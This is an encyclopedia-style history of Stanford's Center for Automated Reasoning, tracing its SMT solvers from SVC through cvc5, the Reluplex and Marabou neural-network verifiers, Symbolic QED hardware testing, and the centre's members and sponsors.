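# The Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur): its origins, founding and development

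## David Dill's verification group and the first solvers, 1987 to 2016

The Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur) is a research centre at Stanford University that builds software for proving that hardware, programs and AI systems meet stated requirements. Its stated mission is to develop new theory, algorithms, tools and practical solutions in automated reasoning, the use of programs to decide whether logical statements hold or to find proofs of them. Clark Barrett has directed the centre since 2021, according to his Stanford University profile. Its best-known line of software began much earlier, in the research group of David Dill, Barrett's doctoral adviser.

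Much of that software is used for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Testing can rarely cover every such input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 500 years. The requirement is written as a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and a proof is only as useful as its specification. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

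One way to automate such proofs is model checking, in which a program tests whether any reachable state of a system breaks a property. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it reaches a bad state or finds no new states. But the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. According to Kroening and Strichman's *Decision Procedures* (2016), this confined early model checkers to hardware consisting mainly of control logic. One solution was to treat a 32-bit word as a single integer and a multiplier as an "uninterpreted function", about which the checker assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

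Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true when the formula combines logic with theories such as those of arithmetic, arrays and functions. A theory is a set of axioms that fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and <. A program that decides these problems is called an SMT solver. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values make the negation true, it is unsatisfiable and the claim always holds. Any values that do make it true are a counterexample to the claim.

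### How an SMT solver works

One example is the claim that, for any function f, f(x) = f(y) whenever x ≤ y and y ≤ x. Its negation is that x ≤ y, y ≤ x and f(x) ≠ f(y) all hold at once. A modern solver refutes this negation as follows.

1. The solver replaces each basic statement with a true/false variable: A for x ≤ y, B for y ≤ x, C for f(x) = f(y). The formula becomes "A and B and not C".
2. A SAT solver, a program for formulas made only of true/false variables, searches for an assignment that works. It finds one: A true, B true, C false.
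3. The solver sends A and B to a procedure for arithmetic, and "not C" to a procedure for functions. Neither finds a contradiction on its own.
4. The arithmetic procedure derives x = y from the two inequalities and passes that equality to the function procedure.
5. The function procedure derives f(x) = f(y) from x = y, which contradicts "not C".
6. The solver records the contradiction as a conflict clause, "not A, or not B, or C", and gives it to the SAT solver. No assignment remains. The negation is unsatisfiable and the claim is proved.

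The search matters more once the formula contains alternatives. Suppose the last part of the negation were "f(x) ≠ f(y) or x < z". The SAT solver might try f(x) ≠ f(y) first and get the same conflict clause, which rules that choice out permanently. It would then try x < z, and the procedures would find no contradiction because x = y = 0 and z = 1 satisfy the formula. Real formulas can contain thousands of such choices, and solvers start checking before the assignment is complete. In the later solver that Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues describe in *cvc5*, the SAT solver passes each basic statement to the specialised procedures as soon as it has a truth value. These procedures may run a light check on a partial assignment and must run a full one on a complete assignment.

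Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published the method behind steps 4 and 5 in 1979. Shankar and Rueß (2002), in *Combining Shostak Theories*, describe it as an exchange of equality information on shared variables. It requires that the theories share no symbol except the equality sign and that each be "stably infinite", meaning that any formula with a solution also has one in an infinite domain. Integers add a further complication. If a = 1, b = 2 and x is an integer from 1 to 2, then x equals a or b, but the solver has no single equality to pass on, so it has to try both.

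### Dill's group and the Stanford Validity Checker

Dill joined the Stanford faculty in 1987, the year he received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, according to the Senate Rules Committee's biography *David L. Dill*. In 1990 and 1991 he and his students designed Murphi, a model checker that engineers later used for cache-coherence protocols, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent. With Rajeev Alur, then a doctoral student at Stanford, Dill also invented timed automata, state machines with real-valued clocks that can be used to verify requirements about deadlines. CAV, the annual Computer-Aided Verification conference, gave Alur and Dill its 2008 award for their work on real-time systems. In 1994 Jerry Burch and Dill published a method for verifying pipelined processors, which work on several instructions at once.

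The solvers grew out of the processor work. Barrett (2003), in *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories*, the doctoral thesis that records this history, reduces the Burch–Dill method to one equation. Let q be any state of the real processor, Impl one step of that processor, Spec one step of the simple machine it should imitate, and Abs a function that translates the processor's states into the simple machine's states. The processor is correct if

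Spec(Abs(q)) = Abs(Impl(q)).

Translating a state and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step and then translating. Verification proves this equation for every state q, while simulation tests only as many states as time allows. Burch and Dill noticed that large parts of the datapath, such as an adder, appear on both sides of the equation, so an uninterpreted function can replace each of them. The proof then has to show only that both machines give the adder the same inputs, not that the adder adds correctly.

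The equation still had to be proved, and the program that became the Stanford Validity Checker (SVC) started as a simple tool that handled only formulas with equality and uninterpreted functions. This was enough for several designs, but harder ones needed more, so the group gradually added arithmetic, arrays (for memories) and bit-vectors (for words of fixed width). Its developers date this line of solvers from *Validity Checking for Combinations of Theories with Equality* (1996), by Barrett, Dill and Jeremy Levitt. After SVC's public release in 1998, people outside Stanford used it for model checking, to support proof assistants and, in one case, to verify an automobile airbag controller.

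SVC searched by splitting cases. It picked a basic statement in the formula, simplified the formula first assuming the statement was true and then assuming it was false, and repeated this until every branch reduced to true or false. The procedure always terminates because a finite formula contains finitely many statements to split on, but the number of branches can grow exponentially.

SVC had weaknesses besides speed. The 1998 release combined its theories in what Barrett calls a "somewhat ad hoc way", loosely following a method that Robert Shostak of the research institute SRI International had published in *Deciding Combinations of Theories* (1984). SVC included some theories that did not meet the method's strict requirements, which reduced the developers' confidence in its answers. This is a serious defect in a verification tool, because a wrong "valid" result can let a broken design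 pass. The code had also outgrown its original architecture, so changes often broke it in unpredictable ways.

Both men also worked at 0-In Design Automation, a hardware verification company. Dill was its chief scientist from July 1995 to September 1996. According to Stanford University, Barrett helped the company build one of the first commercially successful tool sets for assertion-based verification, in which engineers write conditions into a chip design and tools search for ways to violate them. 0-In later became part of Mentor Graphics, which Siemens now owns.

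### Barrett's thesis and the Cooperating Validity Checker

Barrett's thesis is dated September 2002, and he received the degree in 2003. Its signature page lists Dill as principal adviser and Zohar Manna and John Mitchell as the other readers. Barrett aimed to rebuild SVC on firm theory without losing its speed, and his central problem was choosing between two ways of combining theories. The Nelson–Oppen method is more general, but it doesn't explain how to build the procedure for each theory. Shostak's method is narrower but does explain this. It requires a "solver", which rewrites an equation so that a variable stands alone on the left, and a "canonizer", which puts any two equal expressions into the same form.

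The thesis illustrates Shostak's procedure with ordinary linear equations. Given x + 3y − 2z = 1 and x − y − 6z = 1, the algorithm solves the first for x, substitutes the result into the second to get y = −z, then substitutes back to get x = 1 + 5z. This is Gaussian elimination. The algorithm can also handle disequalities, which Gaussian elimination cannot, such as y + x ≠ x − z. After substitution both sides reduce to 1 + 4z, so the three statements contradict one another. Barrett then proved that Shostak's procedure could run inside a variant of Nelson–Oppen, combining Shostak's efficiency with Nelson–Oppen's generality. The appendix that proves the framework correct takes up some 130 pages, which reflects how much the developers wanted to avoid repeating the experience of 1998.

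The framework became the core of the Cooperating Validity Checker (CVC), which Stump, Barrett and Dill presented in *CVC* (2002). The word "cooperating" refers to the exchange of equalities between procedures. CVC handled arrays, linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and user-defined datatypes such as lists and trees. It replaced SVC's case splitting with Chaff, a fast SAT solver from outside the group, modified to pass each choice directly to the theory procedures.

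When those procedures hit a contradiction, CVC identified the current assumptions that had caused it and put only those into the conflict clause. If 500 statements have truth values and three of them conflict, a clause listing only those three excludes every assignment containing them, whereas a clause listing all 500 excludes a single assignment. CVC found the conflicting assumptions by reusing code built for another new feature, which produced proofs that a separate small program could check. A user with such a proof no longer needed to trust the solver's 150,000 lines of code.

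Stump and colleagues timed SVC and CVC on 13 formulas from processor verification. On one, SVC ran for more than 10,000 seconds and CVC finished in 0.7. SVC was faster on four others, though neither tool needed more than four seconds on any of those. Ten of the 13 formulas came from SVC's own test suite, where SVC could be expected to do well. The formula on which it ran for more than 10,000 seconds was not from that suite.

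CVC could produce proofs only with a slow search, because it had no way to extract a proof from Chaff. It could not handle quantifiers ("for all x", "there is an x"), and other programs could not call it as a library. Its arithmetic at first covered only the reals. Berezin, Ganesh and Dill later added integers at Stanford, in *An Online Proof-Producing Decision Procedure for Mixed-Integer Linear Arithmetic*.

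Barrett's thesis built openly on the work of Nelson, Oppen and Shostak, so Stanford University gives it too much credit in saying that it introduced the technique now known as SMT. By 2002 CVC also had several rivals, including ICS from SRI, Simplify from Compaq and Vampyre from Berkeley. The 2021 CAV award, for pioneering work on the theory and practice of SMT, is a fairer guide to who created the field. It went to 21 people, including Barrett, Dill, Aaron Stump and Cesare Tinelli; Bruno Dutertre of SRI; Nikolaj Bjørner, Leonardo de Moura and Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research; and groups in Trento and Barcelona. Nelson, Oppen and Shostak are absent, probably because the award's rules exclude contributions more than 25 years old.

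### The New York University years

Barrett moved to New York University (NYU), where he became an associate professor at the Courant Institute, and development of the solvers gradually moved with him. Developers at both universities still worked on the next version. *CVC Lite* (Barrett and Berezin, 2004) describes a rewrite of CVC, available since August 2003, with a third of the code and comparable speed. By then Barrett was at NYU and Sergey Berezin was at Stanford. CVC3's *Past Contributors* page lists seven developers from Stanford and five from NYU.

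CVC Lite filled most of the gaps. Other programs could call it as a library, and it could reason about integers and reals together. It had its own SAT solver, with proof rules for each kind of step that solver took, so users no longer had to choose between fast search and checkable proofs. It also accepted quantifiers, but only within limits, because they make the logic undecidable and no program can settle every such formula. CVC Lite collected the terms it had already encountered and substituted them for the quantified variable, a simple heuristic that often suffices in practice. The rewrite still lacked the datatypes that CVC had offered, which were in development in 2004.

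Barrett released CVC3 in March 2007 as a joint project of NYU and the University of Iowa, led by him and Tinelli (Barrett 2007, *Announcing CVC3*). Tinelli's Iowa group formally joined the CVC line of solvers with this release. Barrett's thesis had already adopted Tinelli and Mehdi Harandi's account of the Nelson–Oppen method and thanked Tinelli by name, and in 2005 Barrett and Tinelli taught a tutorial at CAV, *Theory and Practice of Decision Procedures for Combinations of Theories*.

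CVC3 kept CVC Lite's code base but improved the theory procedures and the handling of quantifiers, and could use MiniSat, another fast SAT solver, for its search. It also complied with SMT-LIB, the field's common standard for theories and input files, so users could run the same problem on competing solvers (Barrett and Tinelli 2007, *CVC3*). It found users in program verification and at IBM. *From SVC to CVC4* (Barrett 2011) lists its "headaches" as performance, an architecture that was too entangled, and incompleteness on theories that are not stably infinite. The incompleteness arose because the Nelson–Oppen method requires stably infinite theories. The theory of fixed-width words, for instance, does not meet this condition because such words have only finitely many values.

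The two groups decided to write CVC4 from scratch rather than repair CVC3, and released it in 2011. According to CVC4's *History of CVC*, the causes of CVC3's slowness and high memory use lay so deep in its design that selective changes would soon have turned into a rewrite anyway. Like the worked example above, CVC4 had a central SAT solver that passed statements to separate theory procedures, a design called DPLL(T). The theory procedures were new, and CVC4 combined them using "polite combination", a later alternative to Nelson–Oppen that does not require every theory to be stably infinite. It also simplified formulas extensively before the search began.

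Bansal, Barrett and colleagues report in *CVC4* that CVC4 beat CVC3 in every category of the 2012 SMT-COMP, the field's solver competition. CVC4 was competitive with the other solvers but won only one division, for quantifier-free formulas that mix uninterpreted functions with linear arithmetic over the reals. Most of the funding came from public and defence sources, including the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. CVC4 was still the current solver in the series when Barrett returned to Stanford in 2016. Dill retired the following year, according to Stanford University's page *David Dill*.

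## Barrett's return to Stanford and the work before the centre, 2016 to 2020

Barrett had been back at Stanford for about a year when Dill retired in 2017. Dill stopped taking new students but, according to Stanford University, still collaborates with researchers there. There is no known record of a formal handover from Dill's group to Barrett's, but the CVC solvers came back to Stanford with Barrett, and the two men wrote papers together again, including one in 2019.

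### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best known of these joint papers, *Reluplex* (2017), applied SMT solving to neural networks. It presented a solver for neural network verification, the task of proving that a trained network's outputs satisfy a property for a whole range of inputs. Guy Katz, the lead author, wrote it with Barrett, Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, all then at Stanford.

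Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes the positions, headings and speeds of the drone and a nearby intruder and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier design looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers containing a total of 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but most possible inputs remained untested.

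A small example shows why ReLUs make proofs hard. Let x lie between 0 and 3, and let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Can y exceed 1? The simplest method bounds each part separately. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 3] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [−2, 3], which doesn't settle the question. The bounds are loose because they allow the first term to be 3 while the second is 0, and no single x does both. Splitting into two cases fixes this:

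- If x < 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x, which is less than 1.
- If x ≥ 1, the second ReLU outputs x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y never exceeds 1. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so n such ReLUs can produce 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

General-purpose solvers struggled with this problem even on simple queries. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, eight such queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Barrett's own CVC4 and Microsoft's Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSAT answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

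Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs out-of-range values one at a time, while preserving the equations that link the variables. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. The paper illustrates this by checking whether the output of a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

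1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. To preserve the equation for the output, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the pair disagrees. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5, for which an output of 0 is correct. All the values now agree, and the answer is yes.

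Reluplex found this answer without splitting on either ReLU. Repairs can repeat in a cycle, so it splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on variables, which can settle a ReLU without a split. For instance, suppose that y > 1 in the earlier example. Since y = x − ReLU(x − 1) and a ReLU's output is never negative, x must be greater than 1. The second ReLU must then output x − 1, so y equals 1, which contradicts y > 1. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

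Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties. Each network gives every advisory a score, and the lowest score wins.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
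| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
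| Three other checks for consistent advice in a region | 1 each | Proved | 6, 28 and 50 hours |

The two properties failed for different reasons. The 35 failures of the second property came from a fault in the specification. The networks' behaviour was acceptable, because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

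The running time depended heavily on the size of the input region the proof had to cover. In a separate test, Reluplex checked whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. Around one point, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input could do so, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Rounding errors could make these proofs wrong, because Reluplex used floating-point numbers instead of exact arithmetic, which would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee that they are correct.

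They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about true/false formulas. The proof turns each formula into a network. For the clause "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions over all n clauses is n exactly when the whole formula is true. Additional ReLUs keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

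All five authors received the 2024 CAV Award for Reluplex, which the citation credits with applying computer-aided verification to "real-world deep neural networks".

### Can it scale?

Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but these had only about 300 ReLUs, which is very few by modern standards. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, "do not scale". Incomplete verifiers do scale, but they can fail to prove properties that are true. The paper also claims that on some families of networks every complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs. NP-completeness alone doesn't establish this. It would take an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, and even then the worst case may be unlike the networks that people train.

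Stanford's first response was Marabou, which Katz, Huang and colleagues presented in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Dill, Kochenderfer and Barrett were among its 13 authors. Marabou accepted more kinds of network than Reluplex, used the network's overall structure to narrow the search, and could divide a query among several processors. A second version followed in 2024. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extended the Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

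The larger gains came from another approach, which computes bounds on graphics processors (GPUs). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes its leading implementation, α,β-CROWN. The program bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines instead of using a fixed interval. The lower line is ReLU(z) ≥ λz, where λ is any slope from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, λ = 1 gives ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the claim without a split. The poorer choice λ = 0 gives only y ≤ 3. The program therefore adjusts the slopes to get the tightest bound it can. If that bound is still too loose, it splits on ReLUs and bounds thousands of the resulting cases at once.

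This approach has made the ACAS Xu networks easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The queries use the same ten properties for which Reluplex had taken up to 50 hours for a single proof. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created one of the three tools, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

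Tools can now verify larger networks too, though for narrower properties. α,β-CROWN won the competition by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It solved 160 of 200 queries on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, compared with 13,000 parameters in an ACAS Xu network. Each of these queries tested only whether tiny changes to one particular image could change its label. On a set chosen to be difficult, it solved 38 of 60. Wrong answers also remain a problem. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

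Marabou has been less prominent in this newer work. It entered *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), where it ran on ordinary processors, but it was not among the tools in 2026. Memory limits verification on GPUs, because the standard programs need a network's weights and the associated bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on networks with wide layers.

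None of this comes close to verifying an entire large language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. A verifier that uses the model's internal structure can do better, but progress has been modest. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports verifying one behaviour, the closing of quotation marks. That proof covers a specially constructed circuit, not the mechanism the original model learned.

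### Symbolic QED and the CoSA model checkers

Barrett's hardware work at Stanford grew out of a collaboration that began while he was at NYU. He and Subhasish Mitra's group at Stanford developed Symbolic QED, a method for finding bugs in processors. A paper on it won a best-paper award at the 2015 International Test Conference. According to Stanford University, Stanford and NYU jointly own the resulting patent, which was granted in 2020.

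QED stands for Quick Error Detection, a testing technique from Mitra's group. It divides a processor's registers and memory in half, for example into registers 0–15 and 16–31. The test runs each instruction on the first half, repeats it on the second, and compares the results. If both halves started with the same values, any difference reveals a bug. Ordinary QED runs only the tests that engineers give it, so it can miss bugs. It also may not detect an error until hundreds of instructions after it occurs.

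Symbolic QED uses a bounded model checker to choose the tests. The checker examines every possible run up to a fixed number of steps. It starts from a state in which the two halves match and looks for a sequence of instructions that, when followed by its duplicate, leaves them different. It finds the shortest such sequence, which makes the bug easier to diagnose. Engineers don't have to write a separate specification for each instruction, because the requirement is always that the two halves match. The method misses some bugs, such as a processor always subtracting when it should add, because both halves then get the same wrong answer.

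The method was soon applied to industrial designs. *Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores* (2019) describes a trial on three cores used in cars. Engineers had already spent more than five years verifying these designs, so the researchers could compare the bugs that Symbolic QED found with those already on record. Symbolic QED checks only a limited number of steps, so it can miss bugs that appear only after a long run. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (2019) addresses this by starting the check with other instructions already in progress. Small recorders added to the design track when those instructions have finished and which values the test is using.

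Barrett's group also built its own model checkers. The first, CoSA (CoreIR Symbolic Analyzer, 2018), uses SMT solvers to check hardware designs. CoreIR is a format for describing hardware, which *LLHD* (2020) describes as focused on verification and suited to reconfigurable chips. A 2019 paper combined CoSA with Symbolic QED. CoSA's successor, CoSA2, won first place in the 2019 Hardware Model Checking Competition.

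Pono, which the group published in 2021, replaced both. According to the centre's *Tools* page, Pono reasons where possible about whole words, such as a 32-bit number, instead of individual bits. It is built on Smt-Switch, a common interface to different SMT solvers, so users can change the solver without rewriting the model checker. The name is a Hawaiian word for proper, correct or good.

### The Center for AI Safety and the 2019 talk

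In 2019 Barrett became co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a post he still holds. It is separate from both Centaur and the San Francisco non-profit called the Center for AI Safety. It has its own executive director and funding scheme, in which companies pay $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, according to its *Industry Affiliates Program* page. Barrett's work on neural networks fits the remit of both Stanford centres.

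On 9 October 2019 Barrett gave a talk at SRI that brought the strands of his research together and set out three aims. His slides, *Automated Reasoning and the future of Formal Methods* (2019), open with a guessing game about a fast-improving research field whose two-letter abbreviation begins with A, and the answer is automated reasoning (AR).

The first was to improve the core solvers. Of 3,100 bit-vector problems that no solver could handle in 2010, all but 200 had since been solved, more than 2,000 of them in under a second. Barrett argued that large gains were still possible and called for more funding and more people to build solvers. He also wanted solvers to develop alongside their applications, and gave Reluplex as an example.

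The second aim was to make more use of checkable proofs like those CVC had produced. Barrett described SMTCoq, which checks such proofs inside the proof assistant Coq (software for writing proofs and checking them by machine). Proofs could also help developers find faults in their solvers and let different tools rely on each other's results.

The third aim was usability. Experts could already "do great things with formal tools", but Barrett wanted to hide the formal machinery behind simple interfaces so that others could benefit. He gave Symbolic QED as an example.

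Two of these aims, better solvers and usability, correspond to the algorithms and tools and the practical solutions in Centaur's later mission statement, which does not mention proofs. The slides contain no proposal for a centre, so any link between the talk and Centaur's founding is an inference. The slides include a suggestion to use machine learning to tune solvers' settings and strategies, a much smaller role than machine learning later had in Centaur's research.

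## The founding of Centaur in 2021, its mission, members and funding

Centaur probably began in 2021, but there is no known announcement of its founding and no public record of the month. The year comes from Barrett's Stanford University profile, which lists 2021 as the start of his directorship. It is consistent with Centaur's description of 2022 as the first year of its industrial affiliates program, a Stanford arrangement in which companies pay annual fees to support and engage with a research centre.

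The earliest known acknowledgement of Centaur in a paper is also from 2022, when Barbosa and colleagues thanked it, along with many other funders, in their paper on the solver cvc5. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), another paper from Barrett's group in the same conference volume, acknowledges four funders but not Centaur, which may only mean that the centre did not pay for that work.

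The first Centaur event with a known date is a workshop that Barrett organised on 13 July 2022. According to Stanford University's *AI Safety, Centaur, and Data Science Affiliates Program Annual Meeting* (2022), it was the second day of a three-day, invitation-only event that Centaur shared with the Center for AI Safety and a data science program. Mathias Preiner, a Stanford research scientist, probably presented cvc5 there, because the file name of the slides by Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues (2022), *A Versatile and Industrial-Strength SMT Solver*, contains "Preiner" and "CENTAUR22".

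Many of the centre's tools are older than its affiliates program. Upscale's *Scaling Up Formal Tools for POSH Open Source Hardware* describes a Stanford and Princeton project, dated 2018 to 2021, on verifying open-source hardware. The project's five faculty members included Barrett and Mitra, and its tools included cvc5, Pono and Smt-Switch, all of which Centaur now maintains. Centaur may have taken on the long-term maintenance of these tools as the project ended, though this is inferred from the dates and the overlap between the two.

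### The mission and the tools

The mission statement of Centaur has three parts: new theory and algorithms, "world-class tools", and solutions to real-world problems based on automated reasoning.

In 2013 Tim King, Barrett and Bruno Dutertre published a variant of simplex for SMT solvers. It adds up the amounts by which variables are out of range and tries to reduce the total, instead of repairing one variable at a time. cvc5 uses a version of this for linear arithmetic. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* applied the same idea to neural networks. In this version, the total measures how far the ReLUs' trial outputs are from the correct ones, and if it reaches zero, the values are a real solution to the query. A prototype built on Marabou solved 53% more test queries with this method than a comparable search without it.

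In his research statement at Stanford University, Barrett describes the security and dependability of hardware, software and AI as a pressing challenge. He writes that formal methods either need extensive manual effort or are severely limited in scope or scale, and he aims to make them general-purpose, automated and scalable. Centaur's mission statement does not mention hardware, software or AI.

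The centre's tools only partly follow this division. Pono checks hardware and Marabou checks neural networks, but the centre's tools page has no separate category for software verification. The centre contributes to that field largely through its SMT solvers, cvc5 and Bitwuzla, which other groups' verifiers use. Bitwuzla is the more specialised of the two and handles fixed-width words, floating-point numbers, arrays and uninterpreted functions.

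Other tools help developers find faults in the solvers themselves. Murxla generates random but valid sequences of calls to a solver, and ddSMT shrinks an input that triggers a bug so that the bug is easier to diagnose. Pantograph lets machine learning agents search for proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

### Members

In June 2026 Centaur's *People* page listed 21 people: four faculty members, three research scientists, two postdoctoral researchers and twelve PhD students. Besides Barrett, the faculty members were:

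- **Subhasish Mitra**, a professor of computer science and electrical engineering and Barrett's collaborator on Symbolic QED.
- **Caroline Trippel**, an assistant professor in the same two fields, who works on hardware. Upscale lists a 2018 paper by Trippel and others on memory consistency, the rules for when one part of a chip sees another part's changes to memory. Trippel also wrote a 2021 paper with Barrett and Mitra on verifying hardware accelerators.
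- **Thomas Icard**, an associate professor of philosophy, who works on logic, probability and causal modelling, according to a biography from the workshop Beyond Bayes. Icard also studies how agents reason with limited resources.

There is no public record of when Mitra, Trippel or Icard joined the centre.

The research scientists provide continuity, while students and postdoctoral researchers move on faster. Aina Niemetz joined the development of CVC4 in June 2017, according to Stanford University, and is now a senior technical lead of cvc5, as is Preiner. The third research scientist, Nestan Tsiskaridze, had already worked with Barrett and Tinelli on a 2015 paper about text strings. The 2022 cvc5 paper lists ten people with a Stanford affiliation, and only four of them were on the 2026 list: Barrett, Niemetz, Preiner and the PhD student Hanna Lachnitt. Abdalrhman Mohamed signed the 2022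 paper from the University of Iowa and was a PhD student at Stanford by 2026.

An earlier version of Barrett's profile, from about the 2024–25 academic year, lists 13 doctoral students whom he advised or co-advised. Nine of them were on Centaur's 2026 list, along with three newcomers.

The 2026 list is probably incomplete, because the meeting programme of Centaur (2026) includes two PhD students who are not on the list, Elizaveta Pertseva and Daniel Mendoza. Pertseva was one of the 13 students on Barrett's profile. Mendoza had also spoken in 2024, according to the programme of Centaur (2024).

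Some former members are now professors elsewhere. Wu, who worked on Marabou and received a PhD under Barrett in 2024, is an assistant professor at Amherst College. Yoni Zohar, who had posts at both Stanford and Bar-Ilan University in 2022, is on the faculty at Bar-Ilan and is still a senior technical lead of cvc5.

### Sponsors and grants

The founding sponsors were Amazon, AdaCore, Certora and VMware. Three of them had a practical interest in the solvers. Amazon already used CVC4 in Zelkova, its tool for analysing who can access customers' data and services. Certora used it to verify smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and AdaCore used it in SPARK, its system for developing safety-critical programs.

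Centaur offers two levels of membership:

| | Platinum | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Desired commitment | 3 years, renewed annually | 1 year |
| Priority for bug fixes and new features | Top | High |
| Engagement with faculty and students | High | Medium |
| Visiting scholar positions | Included | Additional fee |
| Site visits by faculty | Yes | No |

Both levels include the annual research retreat, seminars, a chat channel, and help with internships and recruiting. At these rates, four members would bring in between $400,000 and $800,000 a year.

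Public money has been at least as important for cvc5. The US National Science Foundation awarded $1.5 million for September 2023 to August 2025. The grant was meant to turn cvc5 from an academic project into an open-source project with a wider community, and it covered workshops, tutorials, rules for governing the project and a plan for sustaining it. Earlier public funders of the solver included NASA, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the US defence research agency. Centaur itself receives gifts and grants from government and other sponsors, according to its *Additional affiliates and sponsors* page. Research on Lean also has philanthropic support, through Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN SMT consortium based proof automation for Lean 4*.

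### How much influence do sponsors have?

Sponsors have some influence over what the centre works on. A member company that depends on cvc5 can have its bug reports and feature requests prioritised, and members can also suggest research problems.

Amazon has the closest known ties to the centre. It gave Barrett one research award in 2020 and two in 2021. In 2023 Barrett became an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, cvc5 now processes about a billion solver calls a day for AWS. Robert Jones, an AWS scientist who had the same doctoral adviser as Barrett, told Amazon Science that their exchanges allow Amazon to "indicate areas of interest" and help Barrett understand the concrete problems the company has when using these tools.

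One of the 2021 awards was for solving SMT problems in the cloud, and the 2022 slides by Barbosa and colleagues list parallel solving as future work. Both fit Amazon's interests, but they are weak evidence of its influence, because developers of any solver would want to use more processors.

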